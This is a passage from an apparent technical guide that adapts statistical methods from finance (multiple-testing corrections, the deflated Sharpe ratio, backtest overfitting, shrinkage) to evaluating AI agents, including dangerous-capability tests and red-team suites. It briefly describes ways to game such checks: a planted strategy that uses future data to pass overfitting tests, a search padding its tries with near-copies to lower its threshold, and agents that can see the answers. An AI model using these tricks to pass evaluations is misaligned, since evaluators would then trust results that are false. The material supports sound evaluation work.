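Barras, Scaillet and Wermers replied to the criticism of their method in *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (2020). They reproduced their critics' results, then showed that other reasonable parameter choices reduce the bias. With data up to 2018, the chance of misclassifying a fund with an alpha of 2 percent falls from 65 to 32 percent. According to Maryland Smith's *Taking Another Look At A Way to Evaluate Mutual Funds* (2020), they also defend the method as simple and fast, but agree that its users should carefully examine how their data arise, especially when samples are small.

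The reply makes the problem smaller, but a method that misses a third of the funds with an alpha of 2 percent still can't show that skill is absent. Weak tests make real alphas look like zero, so 75.4 percent is better understood as a high estimate of the share of zero-alpha funds.

The invented example with 200 agents is just as ambiguous. We would see about the same numbers if 86 agents had no skill, 57 were truly better than the script by one standard error, and 57 were worse by the same amount. On average, 80 agents would then have p-values above 0.5 and 19 would be in the upper tail, but only four or five of those 19 would be false discoveries, instead of 8 out of 20.

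An evaluator can reduce these errors by testing each agent on more tasks. With four times as many tasks, an advantage of one standard error becomes two, and the method misclassifies 18 percent of such agents instead of 65 percent.

### Weighing misses against false discoveries

The corrections limit false discoveries but leave the number of misses to chance. Harvey and Liu (2020), in *False (and Missed) Discoveries in Financial Economics*, estimate both kinds of error with a double bootstrap, so that an investor can choose a limit that balances them. The investor first has to assume what share of the strategies have skill, for example 10 percent. The procedure then has four steps:

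1. Draw months at random with replacement, using the same months for every strategy, and rank the strategies by their t-statistics in the drawn data.
2. Treat the top 10 percent as skilled. In the original data, set their average returns to the values from step 1, and set the average return of every other strategy to zero.
3. Draw months from this artificial history 1,000 times. Each time, apply the proposed limit and count the false discoveries and misses.
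4. Repeat the first three steps 100 times and average the error rates.

The first draw allows for uncertainty about which strategies are best. The second shows how often using the limit would lead to mistakes if the first draw had identified the skilled strategies correctly.

Harvey and Liu applied this to 484 strategies for American stocks. If 10 percent of them have skill, a limit of 2.4 for the t-statistic keeps the false discovery rate at 5 percent. An investor who would accept five misses for every false discovery should use 2.6. Both values are between the usual limit of 2 and the limit of 3 that some researchers recommend. The right limit depends on the data. If no strategy has skill, the limit rises to 3.2 for these strategies and to 4.9 for a set of 18,113 strategies that other researchers built by combining company data in many ways.

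The assumed share of skilled strategies needs checking against the share that pass. With a limit of 2.4, 18 percent of the 484 strategies pass, which is about 87. If only 10 percent of the 484, or about 48, have skill, at least 39 of the 87 must be false discoveries, which is 45 percent rather than 5 percent. The database favours strategies with a good history, so either more than 10 percent have skill or that selection has inflated their returns.

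The best way to measure misses is also debatable. Harvey and Liu divide the number of skilled managers a test misses by the number of managers it declares unskilled. If a test finds three of five skilled managers among 100, the miss rate is 2/97, and among 1,000 it is 2/997. They prefer this measure because finding three good managers among 1,000 is more impressive than finding three among 100. But if the five were dangerous agents, the figure that matters for safety would be the share of them missed, which is 40 percent in both cases.

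The next table applies the idea to agents, again with invented numbers. Of 200 agents, 20 have skill, with expected t-statistics of 2.5, and the other 180 have none. For a buyer, choosing an unskilled agent is five times as bad as missing a skilled one. A safety evaluator is looking for a dangerous skill, so a miss is five times as bad as a false discovery. The less serious error has a weight of 1 in each case.

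| Limit for t | False discoveries | Misses | Buyer's cost | Safety evaluator's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28.6 | 1.3 | 144 | 35 |
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 3.2 | 63 | 28 |
| 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 27 | 35 |
| 2.5 | 1.1 | 10.0 | 16 | 51 |
| 3.0 | 0.2 | 13.8 | 15 | 69 |

The buyer does best with a limit between 2.5 and 3, and the safety evaluator with one near 1.5. At that lower limit, 42 percent of the flagged agents are false discoveries. That may be acceptable if flagging an agent only leads to a closer look.

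Adding up costs is better than fixing the ratio of errors, which Harvey and Liu themselves call a heuristic. Fixing the ratio at one false discovery to five misses would give the buyer a limit of about 2.3, but the buyer's total cost is lowest at about 2.8.

### Agents built on the same model

Suppose the 200 agents are 20 models with ten scaffolds each and, in the extreme case, all ten variants of a model get identical results. Bonferroni is then far too strict. Its limit of 0.00025 is set for 200 chances of a false discovery, but there are only 20, so the actual chance of any false discovery is at most 0.5 percent.

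Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the false discovery rate at 5 percent here, because repeating the p-values multiplies the number of tests and the number of discoveries by the same factor. But each lucky model now produces ten false discoveries. *Empirical Bayes Control of the False Discovery Exceedance* (Basu, Fu and colleagues, 2021) addresses cases in which the actual share of false discoveries varies widely around its average. Its method limits the chance that the share exceeds a chosen value, such as 20 percent.

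The estimate based on large p-values also becomes much less reliable. The standard error of the 80 percent estimate is about 7 percentage points with 200 independent agents and about 22 points with 20 independent models. The 160 agents without skill now belong to 16 models, with ten agents each. The number of lucky agents in the upper 5 percent tail is zero in 44 percent of tests, ten in 37 percent and at least twenty in the other 19 percent. The average is still 8, but if the 20 apparent winners are variants of two models, luck could easily account for all of them.

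Barras and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.08 between two funds' unexplained returns, and their simulations suggested that such correlations did little harm. When Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou let funds with similar investment strategies share additional sources of luck, the estimates varied about five times as much. In a simulated industry where 75 percent of funds had zero alpha, the estimate of that share exceeded 90 percent in more than a quarter of the samples.

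Benjamini and Yekutieli's version of Benjamini-Hochberg works under any kind of dependence, but it is very strict. For ten agents, it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93. Only the first agent in the list of ten p-values would pass, one fewer than with Bonferroni. When Harvey and Liu applied this method to the 484 strategies with a target false discovery rate of 5 percent, the actual rate was less than 1 percent, but there were more misses.

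They also found that ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg stayed within its limit on the 484 strategies but did much worse on the 18,113, even though those were typically less correlated. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the average correlation whether a correction is safe, and should test it with injected skill.

*Controlling False Discovery Rates under Cross-Sectional Correlations* (Komiyama, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) presents another double bootstrap for tests whose correlations are unknown. The method provably controls the false discovery rate, and in the paper's simulations it found more of the real effects than existing methods did. It was designed for financial returns over time, so an evaluator would have to adapt it to tasks and runs.

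A simpler approach is to average the results of each model's ten variants and apply the correction to 20 models instead of 200 agents. This prevents one lucky model from counting as ten discoveries. But averaging can hide one good scaffold among nine poor ones, so an evaluator who cares about individual agents should keep all 200 and swap or resample whole tasks for all of them together.

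## Correcting for the search behind a best result

Correcting for false discoveries requires a result for every agent tested, but an evaluator often sees only the best result of a search. A developer may have tried many prompts, scaffolds, random seeds or checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and published only the highest score. That score overstates the agent's skill, because choosing the highest score also selects for good luck.

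### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose N variants of an agent are equally good, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of σ. On average, the best score is then too high by about σ·K(N), where

K(N) = (1 − γ)·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ·Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e)).

When N is large, the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution roughly follows a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution. The curve peaks at Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. Its unit of width is the gap between that peak and Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(e·N)), the level that one draw in e·N exceeds (e ≈ 2.718). The curve's mean is γ ≈ 0.577 of these units above the peak.

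For ten equally good variants, the two levels are 1.28 and 1.79, so K is 1.57. If σ is 1.5 percentage points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the best variant looks about 2.4 points better than it is (the exact figure is 2.3). This overestimate grows to 3.8 points with 100 variants and 4.9 points with 1,000, so the first ten variants add about as much to it as the next 990.

If the variants differ only in their random seeds, the winner's whole lead is luck. Variants with different prompts or scaffolds can also differ in skill. If their true averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner among ten scores about 2.8 points above the group's average, of which 0.9 points come from skill and 1.9 from luck.

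A leaderboard may not show how many agents each developer tried. If one developer submits a single agent and another tests 20 equally good variants in private and submits the best, the second developer will lead by almost 3 points on average. On Xu and colleagues' simulated leaderboard, the winner's excess of 1.41 points came only from selection among the listed agents. If developers had also chosen each entry from several private tries, the error would have been larger.

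### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Traders choose strategies with backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed in the past. A computer can run thousands of them overnight, so the best one usually looks excellent. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this selection and for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. They first set a threshold, which is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N unskilled strategies would be expected to show:

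SR₀ = √V · K(N).

They then calculate how clearly the winner exceeds it:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀)·√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃·SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 · SR²) ).

- N is the number of strategies tried, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios.
- SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period, and T is the number of periods.
- γ₃ and γ₄ are the skewness and kurtosis of the winner's returns, as in the minimum track record length.
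- Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. By convention, a strategy passes at 0.95.

In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) let GPT-4.1 search for trading strategies among 453 large American stocks, using data from 2017 to 2021. The search log recorded 102 tries, and the best had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69. The threshold was 1.21, which implies that the Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48 across tries. Over five years, the best strategy's margin over the threshold is (1.69 − 1.21) × √5, or 1.07 standard errors, so its DSR is 0.86 and it fails. Had it been the only strategy tried, the threshold would have been zero and the DSR above 0.999.

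A DSR of 0.86 corresponds to a p-value of 0.14 for the hypothesis that the true ratio is no higher than the threshold, not to an 86 percent chance that the strategy is skilled. The test is also stricter than this p-value suggests, because it uses the standard error of a single strategy, while the best of 102 unskilled strategies varies less than half as much from one search to the next. If the 102 strategies were independent and unskilled, with ratios spread as widely as these, the winner would pass in only about 0.2 percent of searches and would have a ratio of 1.69 or more in about 2 percent. The failed test is therefore weak evidence that this strategy lacks skill.

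The correction also depends on counting N correctly. A researcher who makes 100 tries but reports only ten lowers K from 2.53 to 1.57. Near-copies have the opposite effect. If the 100 tries are ten strategies copied ten times each, there are only ten chances to be lucky, and using N = 100 makes K too high. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) found that about 100 tries by a language model amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns. Basing the threshold on this effective number of tries would have lowered it by 0.19 to 0.36.

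In a rising market, a strategy can also have a Sharpe ratio well above zero without any skill or search. Holding all the stocks in equal parts had a Sharpe ratio of 1.15 over the same five years and a DSR of 0.99 as a single strategy. As with any other return, the evaluator should remove the market and style exposures before calculating the DSR.

For trading agents, General Liquidity's *sharpebench (Python)* computes the DSR, the probability of backtest overfitting and several corrections for multiple tests. The user enters the number of tries, which the software can't check. If the user leaves out the spread of Sharpe ratios across those tries, the software uses a yearly standard deviation of 0.5. Up to version 0.19.0, it mistakenly applied that 0.5 to each period. For 200 strategies with daily returns, this raised the threshold for the yearly Sharpe ratio from about 1.4 to 22, which no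 legitimate strategy could pass.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the method of selection instead of the winner's score. Their measure, the PBO, estimates how often the strategy with the best past record goes on to do worse than the median of all the strategies tried. The procedure has five steps:

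1. Make a table with one row for each period and one column for every strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, without reordering them.
3. Choose half of the blocks and find the strategy that did best in them.
4. Rank that strategy against all the others in the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every possible choice of half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

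The PBO is the share of these choices in which the winner ranks below the median. If luck alone decided the winner, the PBO would average 50 percent. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting a strategy if the PBO is above 5 percent.

For AI agents, tasks can take the place of periods. In this invented example, a developer tries four prompts on four blocks of 25 tasks:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
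|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 19 | 16 | 13 | 14 | 62 |
| Prompt 2 | 13 | 15 | 18 | 13 | 59 |
| Prompt 3 | 16 | 13 | 15 | 15 | 59 |
| Prompt 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 | 17 | 59 |

Prompt 1 leads by 3 points. There are six ways to choose two blocks:

| Chosen blocks | Winner | Its rank in the other two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Prompt 1 | 4th |
| C and D | Prompt 2 | 4th |
| A and C | Prompt 1 | 2nd |
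| B and D | Prompt 4 | 4th |
| A and D | Prompt 1 | 2nd |
| B and C | Prompt 2 | 4th |

The winner comes last in four of the six cases, so the PBO is 67 percent. Being the best prompt on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that a prompt would be best on others. The estimate is rough because four prompts allow only four ranks. The evaluator should also keep each family of similar tasks in one block, or a prompt that happens to suit a family will win in both halves.

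Computing the PBO doesn't require a formula for how much luck raises the best of N results, but it does require all N results. It also depends on which other variants are in the table. If a developer adds many poor prompts, the winner will beat the median more easily, and the PBO will fall even though the winner is no better.

### Later data and a strategy that cheats

Gençay's winning strategy had a PBO of only 1 percent, but its Sharpe ratio fell from 1.69 to 0.18 on data from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used. It gained 4.7 percent over those four years, while holding all the stocks gained 40.8 percent. The PBO did not reflect the drop in performance because most of the other strategies lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank while losing nearly all its advantage.

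In another market, the PBO gave a correct warning. Gençay's search over 39 exchange-traded funds had a PBO of 80 percent, and the winner's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 in the years used for the search to −0.23 in the following nine years.

No strategy that a language model found in this study passed all the tests, but some may still reflect skill. In five smaller searches of 18 tries each, all the winners made money from 2022 to 2025. Their Sharpe ratios were between 0.59 and 0.70, about the same as for holding all the stocks. Four years of new data are too few to tell skill from luck at such ratios.

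Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search years and 51.5 in the later ones, and its DSR was 1.00. According to Gençay, it passed the PBO test as well. Both tests are meant to detect lucky results, but this strategy succeeded because it used future returns. It had those returns in every block of data, so its success repeated in each one.

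A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any investor suspicious, but a small leak of future data could raise a mediocre strategy's ratio to a believable 1.5. To find such a leak, an evaluator has to examine what information the strategy received, as Wang did with the look-ahead check for rta-bench-1. In Gençay's system, the language model could only combine approved indicators, none of which used future data. The equivalent safeguard for a coding agent is to block its access to the answers.

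### Searches that can see the threshold

When a result is corrected after the search, the developer learns of the problem only after running all the tries. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay instead recalculated the threshold after every try and accepted a strategy only if it was above the threshold. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 reported finding no acceptable strategy, while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy.

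The rule changed what the searches reported, but we have no evidence that it led to better strategies. In both groups, the 95 percent interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio in later years included zero. These intervals typically extended 0.9 to either side, so the strategies could still have moderate skill. The study also included no strategy with known skill, so it can't show how often the rule would reject a good one.

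Using the threshold to decide when to stop a search can also save money. Gençay stopped three searches once the threshold had been at or above the best result for three tries in a row. Each search ended after 8 or 9 tries and cost about $0.10, compared with $1.80 for a full search.

A search can lower the threshold it has to clear by adding tries that score near the average. Suppose it has made 30 tries and adds 30 more that all score the average. The spread √V falls by 30 percent, while K rises by 13 percent, from 2.07 to 2.35. The threshold therefore falls by about 21 percent, although the best strategy hasn't improved. When Gençay added 30 near-average copies to recorded searches, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18. Setting a minimum for V reduced the drop to 0.05, and a rule that the threshold may never fall prevented it.

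It is unclear whether language models would do this unprompted. When GPT-4.1 could see the threshold, 69 percent of its tries were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65 percent when it could not. With three searches in each group, that difference could easily be luck.

*Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026) has an agent propose rules for ranking stocks, while a fixed program, the "anytime-valid referee", decides which to accept. The referee bets on each rule using only market data from after the agent proposed it, so the agent's earlier tries give it no advantage. The winnings are e-values, so the referee can check them every day. With room for 2,000 proposals and a false discovery rate of 5 percent, the bet on the first accepted rule has to turn 1 dollar into 2,000/0.05, or 40,000 dollars.

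Qu and colleagues replayed up to ten years of Chinese stock prices and counted the accepted rules whose edge was too small. When a simple script proposed the rules, the referee accepted 11.7 such rules per replay, while three shortcuts, such as checking a t-test every day, accepted between 86 and 196. When a language model proposed them, the referee again accepted 11.7 and the shortcuts 37 to 78. These counts favour the referee because they include the days when it was still deciding. When only the days after acceptance are counted, its advantage with the script was 5- to 11-fold.

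The guarantee doesn't cover the language model's replays, because the model may have learned about those years in training. It would hold in live trading, but the referee is slow, taking about 500 trading days to accept a good rule. The portfolio of accepted rules had a Sharpe ratio of 0.33 to 0.50 after costs, compared with 0.59 to 0.77 for a portfolio that added every rule after 126 days. Waiting 500 days and then applying Benjamini-Hochberg, a simpler procedure, let through more weak rules than the referee did but produced a better portfolio. Before choosing a procedure, an evaluator should decide whether it matters more to accept few false finds or to earn the most money.

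### Recording every try

None of these corrections work if nobody recorded the search. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, complained that analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, checked 91 papers on trading with language models. Of the 75 that contained a trading test, only seven adjusted their results for the search. Another 23 reported a number of tries, but in 13 of these the number referred to repeated runs of one configuration with different seeds.

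Repeated seeds measure σ, the noise in one score, but the correction also needs N, the number of different configurations tried. On the stricter count, 17 of the 75 papers reported the size of their search or adjusted for it.

The papers Zhang reviewed come from one collection, and language models classified them. A program checked that every supporting quotation appeared in its paper. A second pass over 18 papers agreed with the first on 89 percent of the codes for the number of tries. Zhang sells research tools in this area but has published the data so that others can check the counts.

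An automatic log is more reliable than a researcher's memory. In Gençay's system, every strategy must go through the same evaluation program, which records it. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so deleting a failed try leaves a detectable break. The system also rejects near-copies before testing them, which brings the recorded number of tries closer to the number of distinct ideas. But no log includes experiments that a developer ran elsewhere before starting the log.

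Developers of coding agents could keep the same kind of log, recording every prompt, scaffold and checkpoint they scored on the development tasks, including those they abandoned after a few runs. Gençay suggests judging a code agent on hidden tests, accounting for how many candidate patches it had scored on the visible ones, but hasn't tried this outside finance.

### Shrinking the winner's score

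With the scores of all the variants, an evaluator can estimate how good the winner really is by moving its score towards the group's average:

estimate = average + B · (score − average), with B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Here τ² is the variance of the variants' true averages, and σ² is the variance that luck adds to a score. B is near 0 if the variants hardly differ in skill, so the estimate is close to the group's average, and near 1 if luck is small, so the estimate is close to the variant's own score.

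Suppose ten prompts average 50 percent and the best scores 53. The variance of the ten scores is 3.25, and repeated runs show that luck contributes 1.5², or 2.25. That leaves 1.00 for τ², so B is 1.00/3.25, or 0.31, and the best prompt's estimated true average is 50.9 percent. About 2 points of its 3-point lead over the average were luck. If every prompt had four rounds and the best still averaged 53, B would be 0.64 and the estimate 51.9.

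The formula doesn't include the number of tries. A larger search produces a higher best score, but B removes the same share of that score's lead, which is the right share on average if the evaluator knows τ² and σ². Shrinkage can also change the ranking of variants that have had different numbers of runs. A prompt that scores 54 in a single round has an estimate of 51.2, while one that averages 53 over four rounds has an estimate of 51.9 and is the better choice.

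For funds, the same calculation gives a B of only about 0.12, using the spread of skill that best fitted Fama and French's data. A typical fund with a measured alpha of 5 percent a year before fees therefore has an estimated true alpha of about 0.6 percent.

Shrinkage has two weaknesses. First, ten prompts are too few to estimate τ² precisely. In the example, the standard error is about 1.5, larger than the estimate of 1.00, so the prompts may not differ in skill at all. Second, the method assumes that the true averages follow a normal distribution. If one prompt fixes a bug that cripples the other nine, it may really be 10 points better, and shrinkage would hide much of that gain. The choice of group also matters. The score of an agent built on a much stronger model should move towards the average of similar agents, not of everything the developer tried.

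### Retesting on fresh tasks

The most direct remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that weren't used in the search. The luck that helped it win doesn't carry over, so the new score doesn't overstate its skill on tasks of that kind. Running the old tasks again isn't enough, because a prompt that happened to suit them would do well every time. The evaluator should also run the baseline agent on the new tasks, since they may be easier or harder.

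Zhang's *Hard to Fool* describes a trading rule, proposed by a language model, for selling options on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the data used for the search and 3.34 on a second set used to check the finalists. On the final set, which the system allows each campaign to open only once, the ratio fell to 0.26. The second set contained only 43 trades, so the ratio of 3.34 was much less certain than it looked.

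Bailey and colleagues object that a held-out set ignores the number of tries. They are right if a developer keeps reusing the same set, because the set then becomes part of the search. If the developer retests ten finalists and reports the best new score, selection again tends to inflate that score. A retest avoids this only if the developer chooses one agent beforehand and reports its new score whatever it is.

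The retest also has to be large enough, and an evaluator who plans it around the winner's original score will usually run far too few rounds. In the example with ten prompts, the winner led the average by 3 points. By the formula for comparing two agents, confirming a gain of that size takes four rounds of each agent. But the estimated true gain is only 0.9 points, which takes about 42 rounds of each to confirm.

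Fama and French raised a similar objection to studies of whether successful funds stay successful. These persistence tests typically rank funds by short-term returns and check whether the winners do well in the next period. Luck largely determines which funds top a short-term ranking, so the tests may show little persistence even when some managers have skill.

The earlier fund figures show how large the problem is. Suppose true alphas have a standard deviation of 1.25 percent a year, and luck moves each fund by 2 percent in a typical month. After one year, the top tenth of 1,308 funds have an average measured alpha of about 12 percent but a true average of only 0.4 percent. Luck moves the group's average the following year by about 0.6 points, even if the funds are independent, so their skill will usually go unnoticed. If funds are ranked on ten years of returns, the top tenth have a true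 average of 1.1 percent, and luck moves their average annual alpha over the next ten years by only 0.2 points.

Short retests of agents can mislead in the same way. If a winning prompt falls to the group's average in one new round, its original score was probably too high, but it may still be the best of the ten.

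## What zero successes can show

An agent that fails a dangerous task in all ten runs may still have a 25 percent success rate. At that rate, it would fail ten times in a row in 5.6 percent of tests, which is unusual but not rare enough to rule out. Zero successes can therefore put an upper limit on the success rate, but can't show that it is zero. More independent runs lower that limit. The remaining danger depends on how often the agent can try again and how much progress it loses when it fails.

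### The exact bound and the rule of three

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each run, n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator rules out every p for which this probability is below 5 percent. The highest rate that remains is the 95 percent upper bound:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n. This shortcut is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations with no complications. They give it for more than 30 patients because it noticeably overstates the bound for smaller groups.

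| Runs without a success | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5 percent chance of error lies above them. The exact intervals given earlier for small samples allow 2.5 percent on each side, so after 20 failures their upper limit is 16.8 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for the one-sided bound.

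A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests agents trained by reinforcement learning, calculates that about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show, with 90 percent confidence, that a simulated robot fails at most 5 percent of the time. At 95 percent confidence, it takes 59 episodes. The paper also suggests adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible, but deciding whether to continue based on the results weakens the guarantee unless the evaluator uses a sequential test.

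The rule of three applies to a kind of failure that the evaluator already has in mind. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The classic Good-Turing estimate of this probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs, so six such kinds in 300 runs give an estimate of 2 percent. The paper's upper bound stays valid even if the developer checks it after every run and stops testing once it is low enough. On recorded sessions of real coding agents, it was also tighter than an ordinary Good-Turing bound, which doesn't allow such checking.

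### From one run to many

A low success rate per run can still mean a high risk if the agent gets many tries. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in m further runs is

1 − (1 − p_max)^m = 1 − 0.05^(m/n).

After 300 clean runs, this bound is 26 percent for the next 30 runs and 95 percent for the next 300. To keep the bound at 1 percent, the evaluator needs about 298 clean test runs for every run in deployment. Testing an agent only as many times as its users will run it therefore gives almost no assurance that it will never succeed in deployment.

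The 95 percent is a worst case rather than a forecast. If the evaluator starts by assuming all success rates are equally likely, the chance of a success in the next 300 runs is 50 percent. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent, it is 29 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have been observed. It recommends using what is already known about the rate, such as results from similar agents.

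The same paper warns that upper bounds can mislead people who use them in later decisions. For example, an agent with no successes in 30 runs has an upper bound of 9.5 percent, while one with 2 successes in 100 runs has an upper bound of 6.2 percent. An evaluator who chose the agent with the lower bound would approve the one that has already done the dangerous task twice.

### When a clean sheet is strong evidence

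Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean sheet should change an evaluator's mind. The tests in question are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and each prompt counts as one run. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate p and an acceptable rate of half that. A clean sheet on n prompts multiplies the odds of the elevated rate by

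[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With p at 1 percent, 138 clean prompts halve these odds. The number needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Purpose of the clean sheet | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the elevated rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Rule out the elevated rate with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
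| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right row depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model seems equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing. To justify release, zero successes must then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100.

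The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is more than enough to detect a harm rate of 1 percent, but a model with a harm rate of 0.01 percent would show no harm on it 81 percent of the time. Kaur treats 100,000 prompts as the most that anyone could feasibly run. Even finding no harm in that many prompts can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. The limit is much higher for long agent tasks, where an evaluator may manage far fewer runs. With only 100 runs, finding no harm can't halve the odds for any rate below about 1.4 percent.

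Kaur also compares a clean sheet with a single harmful reply. These are the effects on the odds of the elevated rate for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

| Elevated rate | No harmful replies | One harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | divided by 13.7 | divided by 6.8 |
| 0.5% | divided by 3.7 | divided by 1.8 |
| 0.2% | divided by 1.7 | multiplied by 1.2 |
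| 0.1% | divided by 1.3 | multiplied by 1.5 |
| 0.01% | divided by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.9 |

The two results carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 0.13 percent. Kaur correctly concludes that the clean sheet is the stronger evidence above that rate, but a single harm is contrary evidence only below about 0.27 percent. The clean sheet therefore outweighs contrary evidence from a single harm only between 0.13 and 0.27 percent. At 1 percent, for example, both results favour the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate should produce about five harmful replies and even one is fewer than expected.

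The comparison also depends on the question. Half the elevated rate may be acceptable for rude replies, but for a dangerous ability the evaluator often wants to know whether the model has it at all. Kaur notes that one reproducible success is then strong evidence that it does, but if successes are rare, seeing none is almost no evidence that it doesn't.

A test that provokes the behaviour more reliably needs far fewer runs. Suppose an expert's full attack succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failed attack then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 9. At a harm rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much. If the attack also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, its failure would divide the odds by only 1.5. Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations, and an evaluator would have to measure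 them on models known to be safe or unsafe. The whole attack counts as one run, however many messages the expert sends.

Another option is to extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit the behaviour, then uses the pattern among the highest estimates to predict the risk across billions of queries. This can cover deployments too large to test directly, but it assumes that the pattern continues beyond the queries tested and that future queries resemble past ones.

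### Bounding one rate and comparing two

If a model gives no harmful replies to 299 prompts, an evaluator can rule out a harm rate of 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that a new model has halved the rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The comparison needs more prompts because both models would produce some harmful replies, and luck affects both counts.

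Finding no harmful replies from one model and a few from another is weak evidence that the models differ. Suppose two models each answer 300 prompts, and the first gives no harmful replies while the second gives three. If both had the same harm rate, all three harmful replies would come from the second model 12 percent of the time. With five harmful replies instead of three, the figure drops to 3 percent.

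Requiring zero harmful replies can also reject acceptable models. If the limit is 1 percent, a model with a harm rate of 0.5 percent is well under it, but has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 prompts without a harmful reply. A model with a rate of 0.1 percent still fails about one time in four. To be likely to pass, a developer therefore needs a model far safer than the limit, or a larger test that permits some harmful replies.

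### The milestone method

An agent may complete a long, dangerous task so rarely that hundreds of full runs all fail. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order, prepares a starting state for each, and tests the agent several times from each state. The evaluator then multiplies the success rates at the milestones to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

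For example, an agent with a 20 percent chance at each of four milestones completes the task 0.16 percent of the time. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the standard error of the estimated completion rate is about 41 percent of the true rate. The same 400 attempts would be enough for about 320 full runs, since most runs end at the first milestone, but the standard error of an estimate from those runs would be 140 percent of the true rate. Most sets of 320 runs would contain no successes.

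One of Phuong and colleagues' tasks was to implement a research paper, and it had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten attempts at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation that initially treats all success rates at each milestone as equally likely. It gave a 97.5 percent probability that the chance of completing the task in one run is below 1 in 2,700. Ten failed full runs alone would give a 97.5 percent upper bound of 31 percent on that chance. The first figure is much lower because it comes from multiplying four small rates, so it depends on the assumption that the agent has to pass all four milestones.

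Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), including co-authors from the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested that assumption on ten tasks in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. They ran each task from start to finish 100 times and each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. They also proved that the method reduces the variance of the estimate when the milestones are necessary.

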